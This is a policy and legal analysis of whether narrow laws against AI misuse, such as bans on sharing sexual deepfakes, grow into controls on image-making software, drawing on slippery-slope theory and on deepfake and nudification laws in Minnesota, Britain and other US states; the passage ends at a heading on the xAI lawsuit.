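# Do narrow AI misuse laws expand into controls on the technology? The historical record

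## What does the claim say, and what would count as a law expanding?

A government that wants to stop people from doing harm with a technology can punish the harm or restrict the technology. Opponents of narrow laws against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that a law against a harmful act grows, over some years, into a law restricting the tool. Lawmakers faced similar choices over copyright, 3D-printed guns, synthetic DNA and encryption before most of them had considered AI, so there is a record to check the warning against.

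Minnesota has enacted both kinds of law against fake nude pictures. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, in effect since August 1, 2023, made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake (a realistic fabricated picture, video or recording of a real person) when the sharer knows or should know that the person did not consent. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor, but the maximum penalty rises to three years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both if, for example, the offender posts the deepfake on a website or means to harass the victim. An online service is not liable merely because someone else posted a deepfake there.

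Three years later, the state passed a law on the software itself. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, effective August 1, 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means producing a realistic image of intimate parts that the original did not show. The civil penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The company can be liable even if nobody shares the picture. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* (2026), a newsletter item on state legislation, described the act as a shift from punishing harmful conduct to targeting the technologies behind it.

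The 2023 act is a conduct rule, meaning a law that punishes a harmful act or its result, whatever tool the offender used. It requires that the fake depend on "technical means", but any software counts. The 2026 act is a tool rule, meaning a law that restricts making, supplying, having or designing the means of doing harm, whether or not harm follows.

### The strong and the weak claim

In the stronger of its two forms, the claim is that narrow misuse laws inevitably become controls on technology. The abstract of a talk by the writer Cory Doctorow, published in the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012), comes close to this. Doctorow described two decades of fighting over copyright as a "skirmish" before a century-long war against the general-purpose computer.

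The weak form of the claim is only that a narrow law makes broader controls on the technology more likely. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which making an attractive decision A ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will later make a decision B that the supporter of A opposes. Volokh thought the claim of logical inevitability might well be mistaken but found this modest version plausible. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, likewise argues that the first step makes the later one more likely, but not necessarily highly likely. If a narrow law raised the chance of a ban on some technology from 2 percent to 6 percent, the weak claim would be true even though a ban would remain unlikely.

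These two claims need different evidence. A narrow law that stayed narrow is a counterexample to the strong form, provided enough time has passed. Without a deadline, defenders of the strong form can always answer that the broader law has not come yet. The weak form is harder to test because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the legislature had rejected the narrow law, which nobody can observe. Volokh had wanted to illustrate the article with real cases of slippage but largely gave up the idea, since it is generally very hard to tell whether A caused B or whether B was coming anyway. A narrow law followed by a broad one fits the weak claim, but a common cause, such as a scandal or a cheaper technology, could also have prompted both laws.

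Volokh also noted in *Slippery Slope June*, a later serialization of the article, that a first step sometimes makes the second less likely, for instance by rousing its opponents. How a narrow law might help or hinder a broader one is a separate question.

According to Volokh, someone deciding whether to support a narrow law has to weigh how good that law is, how bad the broader controls would be, and how likely the law is to lead others to adopt them. History bears mainly on the last question. A reader who favors controls on image software can fully accept the slippery-slope claim and take it as a reason to vote for the narrow law.

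### Five levels of control

Many of the technologies in dispute are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Laws on tools therefore have to distinguish dedicated tools from general ones. A dedicated tool, such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs, is designed or marketed mainly for the harmful act. A general tool, such as an image model or a 3D printer, has wide lawful use, but some people also misuse it.

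The line between them is hard to draft. The Council of Europe, a treaty organization of European states, included an offense of supplying hacking tools in its Convention on Cybercrime. The convention's *Explanatory Report* says that hackers often need tools, that this demand feeds a black market, and that the criminal law should therefore act "at the source", before anyone breaks into a computer. The drafters argued at length over which tools to cover. Covering only devices made exclusively for crime would have created nearly impossible problems of proof, while covering all devices would have made guilt depend on intent alone. They settled on devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offense, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use products. They also required proof of a specific intent to commit the offense.

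Laws range from those that restrict conduct to those that restrict tools, with others in between. The examples below are invented and involve a town where people forge parking permits.

| Level | What the law controls | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful conduct | The town fines drivers who park on a forged permit. |
| 2 | Hosting or spreading harmful output or instructions | The town orders a neighborhood website to take down a template for forging permits. |
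| 3 | Dedicated tools | The town bans the sale of a kit advertised for forging permits. |
| 4 | Safeguards or screening required of general tools | The town requires every color printer on sale to refuse to print the permit's pattern. |
| 5 | Licensing, export control or prohibition of the technology itself | The town requires a license to own a color printer. |

Level 1 consists of conduct rules, and levels 3 to 5 consist of tool rules. Level 2 has elements of both, because a finished forgery is a product of the offense while a template is a means of committing it. Sharing a fake nude is a kind of spreading, but it belongs at level 1 because the sharing itself is the injury. A law reaches level 2 when it puts a duty on the host or forbids people to pass on instructions that someone else might follow.

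Some statutes operate at more than one level, and this report counts each at the highest level it reaches. Minnesota's 2026 act operates at level 3 when applied to an app built for nudification. But it has no exception for products with other uses, so the owner of a general image model must also find a way to stop users from nudifying with it, which is level 4. The act exempts software that requires the user's own "technical skill", defined as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. This exemption seems to cover photo editing by hand.

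The scale measures a law's distance from the harmful act, which matters but does not by itself make the law good or bad. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a similar sequence, the Misuse Chain, in which a policy can limit the capabilities that people have, limit the harm once misuse occurs, or respond afterward, for example by punishing the offender. The paper describes limits on capabilities as often blunt, because they apply before anyone knows what a given user will do. A court trying a deepfake case can look at the picture, the victim and the purpose, none of which are known when a company trains an image model.

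They propose judging each measure by its Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the harm from misuse relative to the benefit from lawful use. The second is the share of misuse the measure blocks relative to the share of lawful use it blocks. For illustration, suppose an image model receives 1,000 lawful requests for every abusive one, and an abusive request does 100 times as much harm as a lawful request does good. The first ratio is then 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. A filter that blocks 80 percent of abusive requests and 2 percent of lawful ones has a second ratio of 40. The product is 4, so the filter prevents four times as much harm as the benefit it blocks. A ban on the model blocks all requests, so the second ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1, which means the ban blocks ten times as much benefit as the harm it prevents.

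The same calculation can favor a ban on a dedicated tool with hardly any lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in pictures, as an example of a capability that society should prefer not to exist. So a law may improve by moving from level 1 to level 3. People who disagree about the merits of that move should still be able to agree on whether it happened.

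### What counts as an expansion

Testing whether a law expanded requires four facts: the level at which it started; whether that level later rose, fell or stayed the same; how many years each step took; and whether the later law is in force, pending or blocked.

Minnesota's law started at level 1 in 2023 and rose to level 4 in 2026, with three years between the effective dates. On October 2, two months after the 2026 act took effect, a federal appeals court put it on hold, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News (*U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had asked for the order while it pursues a claim that the act violates the constitutional protection of free speech. A lower court had denied xAI's request a month earlier. Minnesota therefore moved from conduct to tools if we count enactments, but not if we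 count only the rules that companies had to obey on October 3.

A law's starting level matters because some laws covered tools from the start. The Convention on Cybercrime contains both the offense of breaking into computers and the offense of supplying the means to do it. A country that adopted the two together did not expand from one to the other. Tool rules also predate the digital era. The Council of Europe's drafters cited a 1929 treaty on counterfeit currency as having taken a similar approach.

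A rise in level is easy to confuse with two other changes. One is wider scope at the same level, where the law covers more harms, victims or offenders but still punishes only conduct. Minnesota's 2023 act, for example, also made it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without consent in the 90 days before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. This crime addresses a second harm but is also at level 1. If the legislature had added it some years later, opponents could fairly have said that deepfake law was expanding, but the law would have been no closer to controlling the software.

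The other is a harsher penalty. Doubling Minnesota's maximum sentence for sharing a fake nude would affect offenders but not software companies. Severity and level can vary independently. The state's conduct rule carries prison time, while its tool rule relies on lawsuits and civil penalties.

Widening a law's scope also raises its level on the scale in one case, when a legislature loosens the definition of a dedicated tool until it covers ordinary products. An amendment of only a few words can do this, so definitions need as much attention as new statutes.

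### Why five well-known histories cannot give a rate

Deepfakes, copyright, 3D-printed guns, synthetic DNA and encryption are the natural places to look for expansion, but people know these histories because something happened in them. Even encryption, where the controls loosened, is famous for a fight over controls. A conduct rule that prosecutors used now and then and nobody ever proposed to extend gets little attention. These five cases therefore can't show how often narrow laws expand, because the total number of narrow laws could be six or five hundred.

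Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it can mislead even serious scholars. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They found that all of these governments had tightly controlled labor, and concluded that repressing labor helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But stagnant economies had repressed labor just as often, and in a much larger sample that included the slow growers, the figure fell to 7 percent and the slope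 turned slightly negative.

Geddes concluded only that the chosen cases could not support the theory, not that the theory was false. She also warned about choosing where a case study ends. That warning applies here because an account of Minnesota that stopped in September 2026 would have ended with a tool rule in force.

A warning about a slippery slope can also prevent the slide it predicts. Rizzo and Whitman therefore distinguish the slippery-slope argument from the slippery-slope event. If the argument persuades enough people, they refuse the first step and the event never occurs. The same warning might instead lead a legislature to pass the narrow law and then refuse to extend it. The law would then stay narrow partly because people feared it would expand, so its staying narrow would not be evidence against that fear.

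Volokh suggested studying situations in which a slope looked plausible but no slippage occurred. Such cases supply part of what the five histories lack, but estimating how often narrow laws expand would require a list of such laws chosen regardless of what became of them. By Geddes's reasoning, the five histories can still be used to explain differences among themselves, even though they were picked for their outcome. Examples include why controls tightened in one field and loosened in another, or why one step took three years and another took thirty.

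## By what routes could a narrow law lead to a broader one?

Explaining why controls tightened in one field and loosened in another requires knowing how one law could help bring about the next. In the 2003 article, Volokh described six main routes from a narrow law, A, to a broader one, B. Most of them work even if everyone can see the difference between the two laws.

Volokh's running example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. Registration could teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state may withdraw, or it could seem too small a step to be worth fighting. It could give gun control campaigners momentum. It could discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. It could also let the police know whose homes to search and give them legal grounds for searching. Volokh found only the two effects on searches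 fairly plausible in this case, but thought other routes might matter more elsewhere.

### Cheaper enforcement and failed enforcement

In a cost-lowering slippery slope, A provides something that B also needs. A government that wants to confiscate guns but has no register must search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will ignore the order. With a register, the police can go straight to the owners who have not complied. Registration can also remove a legal obstacle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a general search of everyone's houses for guns, but a registration record may give a judge enough reason to issue a warrant for one house. Confiscation becomes more practical, and so more attractive to some voters, even if nobody has changed their mind about guns. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh thought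 it impossible to be sure that registration had helped cause it.

A hypothetical about street cameras shows how adopting a limited measure can win votes for a broader one. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose all police cameras, 20 percent would accept them only if the police soon erase the tapes, and 60 percent would also like face recognition and a permanent archive. In each of the last two groups, three in ten think cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system gets 42 percent and fails, while limited cameras get 56 percent and pass. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and the full system passes with 60 percent.

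A narrow law can also lead to a broader one by giving the government experience. Officials who run a small school voucher program learn how to run a large one, which reassures voters who liked the idea but expected the government to bungle it.

An enforcement-need slippery slope begins when people ignore the narrow law. Volokh's example is a marijuana ban with light penalties. Some voters would have preferred to keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned, they dislike seeing people flout the ban even more than they dislike the ban itself. They come to support intrusive searches and stiff sentences that they would have voted against while the drug was legal. William Howard Taft made a similar shift. He opposed alcohol prohibition beforehand as unenforceable, but once it was law, he was willing, as chief justice, to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

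Volokh had overlooked this route in an earlier newspaper article defending red-light cameras, which photograph the driver and the license plate. Readers pointed out that drivers could escape a ticket by wearing floppy hats and large sunglasses. Voters might then press for a law fining the car's owner, regardless of who was driving.

A law against sharing fake nudes leaves an enforcement gap, the harm that continues because the authorities cannot find, reach or deter the offenders. The companies that supply the software may be easier to find. If most users have to go through a few of them, those companies form a chokepoint, a small set of sellers or operators whom the law can reach. Lawmakers may then move from regulating the conduct to regulating the tool, much as they might pursue a vehicle's owner when the driver is hard to identify. Of the six routes, this one applies most directly to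 AI misuse.

### A compromise that cannot last

The swing voters in the marijuana example have multi-peaked preferences. If the options are ordered from no law to a narrow law to a broad one, people with two peaks like both ends better than the middle, whereas people with a single peak like options less the further they are from their favorite.

A middle position is fairly stable if every voter has one favorite option and likes the others less the further they are from it. Volokh imagines 30 percent of voters wanting no cameras, 40 percent wanting limited ones and 30 percent wanting full surveillance. The moderates can vote with the supporters of full surveillance to install limited cameras, and later with the opponents of cameras to keep them limited.

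Voters whose preferences have two peaks upset this arrangement. Suppose a legislature of 100 members is debating fake nudes. The narrow law would punish people who share them, and the broad law would also put duties on image software. Changing the law takes 55 votes, a threshold Volokh uses to represent vetoes, second chambers and other advantages of the status quo. The voting blocs in this example are invented.

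| Bloc | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictors | 50 | Broad law | Narrow law | No law |
| Moderates | 25 | Narrow law | No law | Broad law |
| All-or-nothing | 25 | No law | Broad law | Narrow law |

If someone proposes the broad law first, it gets only the restrictors' 50 votes and fails. The narrow law passes with 75 votes, from the restrictors and the moderates. The all-or-nothing members consider the narrow law unenforceable and like it less than either the broad law or no law. They therefore join the restrictors, and the broad law passes with 75 votes. Repeal would get only 50, so the broad law stays. The moderates, whose votes were needed to pass the narrow law, end up with the outcome they like least.

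Rizzo and Whitman give a starker case, in which A is generous welfare and B adds tight limits on immigration. Three blocs hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the vote. A passes with 51 percent, and then B passes with 51 percent, although 98 percent prefer the original policy to B. Under simple majority rule, those 98 percent could vote to go back, so the result lasts only if policies are hard to reverse, which Rizzo and Whitman say is often the case.

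A sense of fairness can divide voters in the same way. Some people might prefer no school vouchers at all but think that, if secular private schools accept them, religious schools should too. Similarly, once a law covers one kind of software, people who think competing software should face the same rules could vote for a broader law. All these vote counts are hypothetical. They show that a narrow law could lead to a broader one without anyone being confused, but this route requires a sizable bloc of legislators who dislike the middle option.

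### Attitudes, attention and power

In an attitude-altering slippery slope, a narrow law leads to a broader one by changing what people believe. Most voters have no time to study drug policy or police powers, so they reasonably treat the existence of a law as some evidence that its premise is sound. A broader law that rests on the same premise then seems more reasonable. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialed. When Congress debated tracking email addresses and web visits in 2001, most people on both sides assumed that ruling was correct and argued about whether the internet was like the telephone.

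Volokh cites one survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers told respondents that Congress had enacted them. That is a large effect, but it concerns a policy Congress had already adopted, so it doesn't show whether approval would carry over to a broader one. Volokh expected attitudes to shift most where voters have no strong views, the subject seems technical and the public trusts the lawmakers.

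People may also support a broader law because they wrongly believe the narrow one worked. If crime falls after a new gun law for unrelated reasons, voters may credit the law and ask for a stricter one.

Small-change tolerance works through inattention and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A ban on .50-caliber rifles affects few owners, so most voters ignore it or defer to whichever politicians and newspapers they usually trust. Reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step, and opponents do not want to look like extremists by fighting every one. The broader law can therefore arrive as a series of minor amendments, some of them presented as closing loopholes. The mayor of Stockton, California, defended a local ban on assault weapons in 1991 by saying that change had to come one step at a time. But small steps can also provoke more resistance than a single large one, as Volokh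 acknowledged, because people who oppose every tax increase on principle, for example, will fight ten small increases harder than one big one.

In a political-power slippery slope, the first law changes who votes or lobbies on later ones. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half support it by 75 to 25. The ban then has 47.5 percent support. If a first law requires new buyers to take expensive safety classes, and gun owners shrink over the years to 40 percent of voters, support for the ban rises to 53 percent, even though opinion within each group is unchanged. A law can also create a lobby. Legalizing marijuana, for example, would create an industry that might press for the right to advertise. Similarly, a law that requires screening gives screening companies a reason to want more of it.

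Political momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators do not know exactly how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they judge by recent results. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, which required background checks for gun buyers, in May 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Colleagues who believed him would be more willing to vote for the next gun control bill. But in October the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill, as Volokh mentions in a footnote. Congress did restrict such weapons in 1994, so whether the Brady Bill vote seems to have built momentum depends on whether the account ends in 1991 or 1994.

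### Vague words and general reasons

Rizzo and Whitman focus more on how accepting one argument makes the next harder to reject. This can happen when a rule's wording is vague. In a simple example, cases fall on a scale from 0, the clearest case against applying the rule, to 1, the clearest case for it, and judges treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court applies the rule to a case at 0.95. The next case, at 0.9, is similar, so the court follows precedent and applies the rule again. Then comes a case at 0.85, and after enough such steps the court applies the rule to a case at 0.1. Each comparison was reasonable, but the first and last cases have little in common.

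Courts could extend a ban on software "designed primarily" for abuse from an app sold for undressing people in photos to an editing program whose owner merely knows about some misuse. The direction of precedent depends on which cases they hear first. If the early cases involve innocent products, precedent will favor leaving tools alone.

Judges and legislators rely on a theory, stated or not, to decide what counts as similar. A banana is like an orange if the question is about fruit, and like a cigar if the question is about shape. The reason a legislature gives for a narrow law therefore affects where that law might lead, even if the wording would be the same under a different reason. If a legislature bans a nudification app because it has almost no lawful use, that reason applies only to dedicated tools. But if the reason is that the app makes abuse easy, it also applies to a general image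 model.

Sympathy can also weaken a rule. Rizzo and Whitman describe a judge who wants to make an exception for a deserving person but also wants a reputation for following precedent. Only the most compassionate judge makes the first exception. Other judges can then cite it as a similar case, so each new exception does less harm to a judge's reputation. In a misuse case, the deserving person might be a victim whose abuser nobody can identify, leaving a software company as the only available defendant.

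### Why the line might hold

Skeptics reply that legislatures draw lines all the time. Volokh quotes the legal scholar Wibren van der Burg, who argued that people who trust their democracy's checks and balances can expect it to be able to stop later, so it need not stop now. The usual answer is that different people will make the later decision. A moderate who votes for a narrow law cannot control the next legislature, which may be able to refuse a broader one but not want to.

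A harder objection is that future voters who choose B may be right. Rizzo and Whitman respond that A can create the circumstances that make B look attractive. Under publicly funded healthcare, for example, taxpayers pay for one another's risky habits, which gives them a reason to regulate diets. Opponents of diet rules can fairly count this against publicly funded healthcare. But sometimes A provides good evidence for B, and Volokh conceded that some people would call learning what others call desensitization.

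Rejecting every narrow law for fear of a broader one also does harm. Societies accept police departments, even though the police in some places have become the instrument of a police state. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss when voters reject a useful law only because they fear what may follow it. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators think a law against sharing fake nudes is good in itself, but ten of them vote no because they expect it to lead to software rules. If the law needs 55 votes, it fails, and victims go without protection even if nobody would have proposed the software rules.

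Several things can reduce that fear. A constitutional right that rules out B makes A safer to support, so constitutional protection for gun ownership could make modest gun controls easier to pass. Legislators can loosen an old restriction when they add a new one, so that neither side looks like the winner. They can also write the limit into A. Volokh suggested that a law authorizing red-light cameras could expressly rule out fining the owner for someone else's driving. Later legislators could override such a clause, though doing so might embarrass them.

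### The difference A makes

Volokh's definition of a slippery slope amounts to a claim that this difference is materially above zero:

P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

The effect of a narrow law is the chance of the broader law if the legislature passes the narrow one, minus the chance if it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 30 percent chance of regulating image software within ten years if it bans the sharing of fake nudes, and a 22 percent chance if it does not. The ban then raises the chance by 8 percentage points. If 100 such states passed the ban, about 30 would go on to regulate the software, and opponents in all 30 could say they had predicted it, but about 22 of those states would have regulated it without the ban.

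Someone who thinks software regulation would do 50 units of harm should therefore count 8 percent of that, or 4 units, against the narrow law. If the law does 10 units of good, it is worth passing as long as it raises the chance of software regulation by less than 20 percentage points. Passing it could also lower that chance. If rejecting the law would anger voters enough to raise the chance of software regulation to 35 percent, passing it would lower the chance by 5 points.

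Comparing states that passed A with states that did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the difference when both laws have a common cause. In the next invented example, some states have had a scandal over fake nudes.

| States | Passed A | Of these, passed B | Did not pass A | Of these, passed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a scandal | 15 | 9 (60%) | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 30 without a scandal | 10 | 1 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
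| All 50 | 25 | 10 (40%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |

Across all 50 states, those with the narrow law are twice as likely to have the broad one, because scandals produced both laws. States that had a scandal are equally likely to have the broad law whether or not they have the narrow one, and the same is true of states that had no scandal.

### Traces in the record

In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, discussing minors' access to cigarette machines, said that there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh quotes the two news items without comment. They show that the ban came despite the official's reassurance, but not whether the earlier policy contributed to it or attitudes to smoking had changed anyway.

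More detailed evidence can help to separate these explanations, because each route should leave its own traces.

| Route | Traces to look for |
|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | B reuses A's definitions, register, agency or equipment. |
| Enforcement need | B's sponsors cite the failure of A, for example many complaints and few convictions. |
| Attitude-altering | Support for B rises after A passes, and by more than in places without A. Debaters take A for granted and argue from it by analogy. |
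| Small-change tolerance | B arrives through a run of amendments that attract little press or opposition. |
| Political power | A group that A created or enlarged lobbies for B, or A has reduced the number of people who would resist B. |
| Political momentum | A's sponsors return with B soon after winning, and wavering legislators switch sides. |
| Vague terms and general reasons | Courts or regulators stretch a word in A case by case, or legislators apply A's stated rationale to new products. |

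If a common cause produced both laws, the pattern should be different. Places that never passed the narrow law would adopt the broader one at about the same time as places that did. Adoption would follow a scandal or the release of a cheap new product, regardless of how old the narrow law was. Sponsors would talk about the scandal and hardly mention the narrow law, and the broader law might use new definitions and a different agency.

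None of these traces is conclusive. Sponsors may cite an earlier law's failure because it is persuasive, even if they would have introduced the bill anyway. Drafters copy definitions to save time, which shows that A made B easier to write but not that B would have failed without A. A state that adopts B without A may have copied B from a state that had both, so A could still have contributed. A scandal and an enforcement gap can also work together, since people may be outraged partly because the existing law did nothing.

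Routes are also too easy to find after the fact. Researchers can attribute a broader law to the need for enforcement if the narrow law failed, or to voters' enthusiasm for more of the same if it seemed to succeed. The most useful comparison is therefore between places that experienced the same scandal or new product at the same time, some with a narrow law already in force and some without. If broader laws follow sooner or more often in the places that had a narrow law, the narrow law probably helped bring them about.

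## Did deepfake laws move from offenders to image-making software?

Deepfakes come close to offering that comparison. In 2026, Britain, Minnesota and the European Union each adopted rules on software that makes fake nudes, a few months after the same scandal. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced an estimated 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days around the turn of the year. The three jurisdictions had been punishing offenders for very different lengths of time. Britain's first law on sharing private sexual pictures dated from 2015 and Minnesota's deepfake law from 2023, while the EU had given member states until June 2027 to pass such laws.

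Deepfake law moved from offenders to software in all three places and within about a year. It is harder to establish how much the older laws influenced this change.

### Britain, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual photograph or film of someone without consent and with intent to cause distress. The offense covered only real pictures and expressly excluded any that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not apply to pasting a colleague's face onto a pornographic photograph.

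The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced that offense with one that covers any picture that shows "or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, which brought in deepfakes. For the basic version, prosecutors no longer had to prove an intent to cause distress. The act also required platforms to deal with illegal content, so it reaches level 2 (rules on hosting and spreading). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it a crime to create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. This is still level 1, because it punishes making a particular picture of a particular victim, whatever software the offender used.

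By the end of 2025, deepfake laws had therefore widened in scope over ten years and placed some duties on hosts, but no British rule on the tools was in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* changed that by creating two offenses, one for software that makes child sexual abuse images and one for software that makes fake intimate pictures in general.

The child abuse offense covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for use in creating such images. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offense can apply to a model file on a laptop as well as to a website. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defense if they received the software unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was. There are also defenses for police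 work, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, but not for having installed safeguards. Hosting companies are not liable if they promptly remove such software once they know about it.

The government gave its reasons in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Making, possessing or distributing the images was already illegal, but doing the same with the models that offenders had tuned to produce them was not. Offenders were taking off-the-shelf image models, training them further on abuse imagery or pictures of a specific child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered one web page linking to models built on the likenesses of 128 named victims.

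Ministers also promised in the factsheet that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers". They described it as a ban on adapting, possessing and supplying these models, but the statute also covers making them, since it begins with "make or adapt". Ordinary developers therefore depend on the words "for use for creating" such images for protection. A general image model does not meet that description merely because someone could misuse it. On that reading, the offense is at level 3, a rule on dedicated tools. It had not come into force by late August 2026.

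The second offense has been in force since June 29, 2026. It applies to people who build or modify software to produce what the act calls "purported intimate images", and to people who supply or offer such software. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing the software is not an offense, but using it on someone without their consent is a crime under the 2025 law on creating pictures.

This offense is harder to place on the scale. It is at level 3 and arguably reaches level 4, where the law demands safeguards in general tools. Whether someone supplies a thing "for use as" a generator depends on what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances, so a disclaimer in the terms of service is unlikely to save an app that plainly exists to undress people. But the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also gives a defense to anyone who proves they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent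 use without consent. Few sellers of dedicated undressing apps could prove that. The defense is most useful to companies whose products do many other things, and its inclusion suggests that Parliament expected some of them to need it. A general image model sold with an explicit mode and weak filters might well fall within the offense.

On the same day in June, a new level 2 duty took effect, requiring platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report by the person shown.

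The drafting shows some signs that existing conduct rules made the newer laws easier to write, an effect discussed in the previous section. The generator offense takes its definition of a purported intimate image from the 2025 offense of creating one, and the takedown duty takes its definition from the 2023 offense of sharing. The child abuse offense weakens the inference that this ease led to rules on software. Its definition of an indecent photograph comes from a 1978 act, which Parliament extended to realistic fakes in 1994, so a usable definition existed for decades without leading to such a rule. The new factor in the 2020s was cheap software that could make the pictures.

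### American states and the federal law

Early American deepfake laws applied to people who made or shared the images. In 2019, Virginia extended its criminal law against spreading intimate images to cover fakes, and California gave victims a right to sue. Most states have since passed similar laws.

Tennessee included tools in its first law on cloned voices, the ELVIS Act of 2024, which the music industry sought after AI programs began imitating singers. The act makes it unlawful to use a person's voice commercially without permission. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available an algorithm or other tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. This clause puts the act at level 3, so the law on voices started there and did not expand. For photographs, the act amended a 1984 law that protected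 names, photographs and likenesses against unauthorized use in advertising but had no clause on tools. Tennessee therefore expanded from level 1 to level 3 over forty years if the history starts with the 1984 law, and did not expand if it starts with the 2024 act.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, whether the pictures are real or fake (level 1). The same statute requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request (level 2), a rule that took effect in May 2026 after a one-year grace period. A news report, *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps*, noted that the act gives victims no right to sue for damages. The Senate had twice passed a bill to create that right, the DEFIANCE Act, but the House had not voted on it.

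No federal statute followed Tennessee in covering the tools. Minnesota went further than Tennessee, after a case that its 2023 law could not touch.

### Eighty women and no apparent crime

In June 2024 Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student, learned that a man she knew well had used pictures from her social media to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to about 80 other women, many of whom knew one another. Kelley, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley told legislators about this at a February 2026 hearing, covered in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony that Hurley missed two months of work and went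 into debt, partly from helping to find and warn the other women.

The man had apparently committed no crime, because the women were adults and he had not distributed the pictures, according to Newsio's (2025) repost of a CNBC investigation. Minnesota's 2023 law covered only sharing, which victims may struggle to prove even when they suspect it. Kelley complained in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* that victims carry the burden of showing dissemination, "and sometimes we just don't have it."

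This is an enforcement gap, and the victims and sponsors openly based their arguments on it, but it doesn't by itself explain why Minnesota chose to regulate software. The women knew who had made the pictures, but no law prohibited making them. The legislature could have passed one at level 1, as Britain did in 2025. The state later gave three reasons for regulating the software instead: more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is, some images are kept where police can hardly find them, and a criminal law needs an identifiable human offender within the state's reach. These are good reasons for regulating tools in general, but none of them was the obstacle in the case that started the campaign.

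The campaign also predates the Grok scandal. The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025) reported that Senator Erin Maye Quade presented a bill with two of the victims on February 24, 2025. The House version, H.F. 1606, followed two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The bill took another 14 months to pass. At the February 2026 hearing, its chief author, Representative Jessica Hanson, still described apps "readily available in nearly every app store." By late March, the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN was giving legislators the Grok estimates.

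The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. The one opponent, Representative Drew Roach, argued that the bill did not get at the root cause, which is closer to saying that it did too little than that it went too far.

A picture counts as nudified under the act only if it shows an intimate part that the original did not and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. Besides the civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, the act lets victims sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. It also bans advertising for the tools.

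The text's technical-skill exemption matters for general tools because it depends on the product rather than the user's training, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the House research department's nonpartisan summary. The exemption does not apply when a professional retoucher types a request into an image generator, because the generator would have done the same for anyone.

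The act also provides no defense for a company whose safeguards fail. A company must not "allow" a user to nudify a picture, even if it tried hard to stop it.

### X.AI v. Ellison

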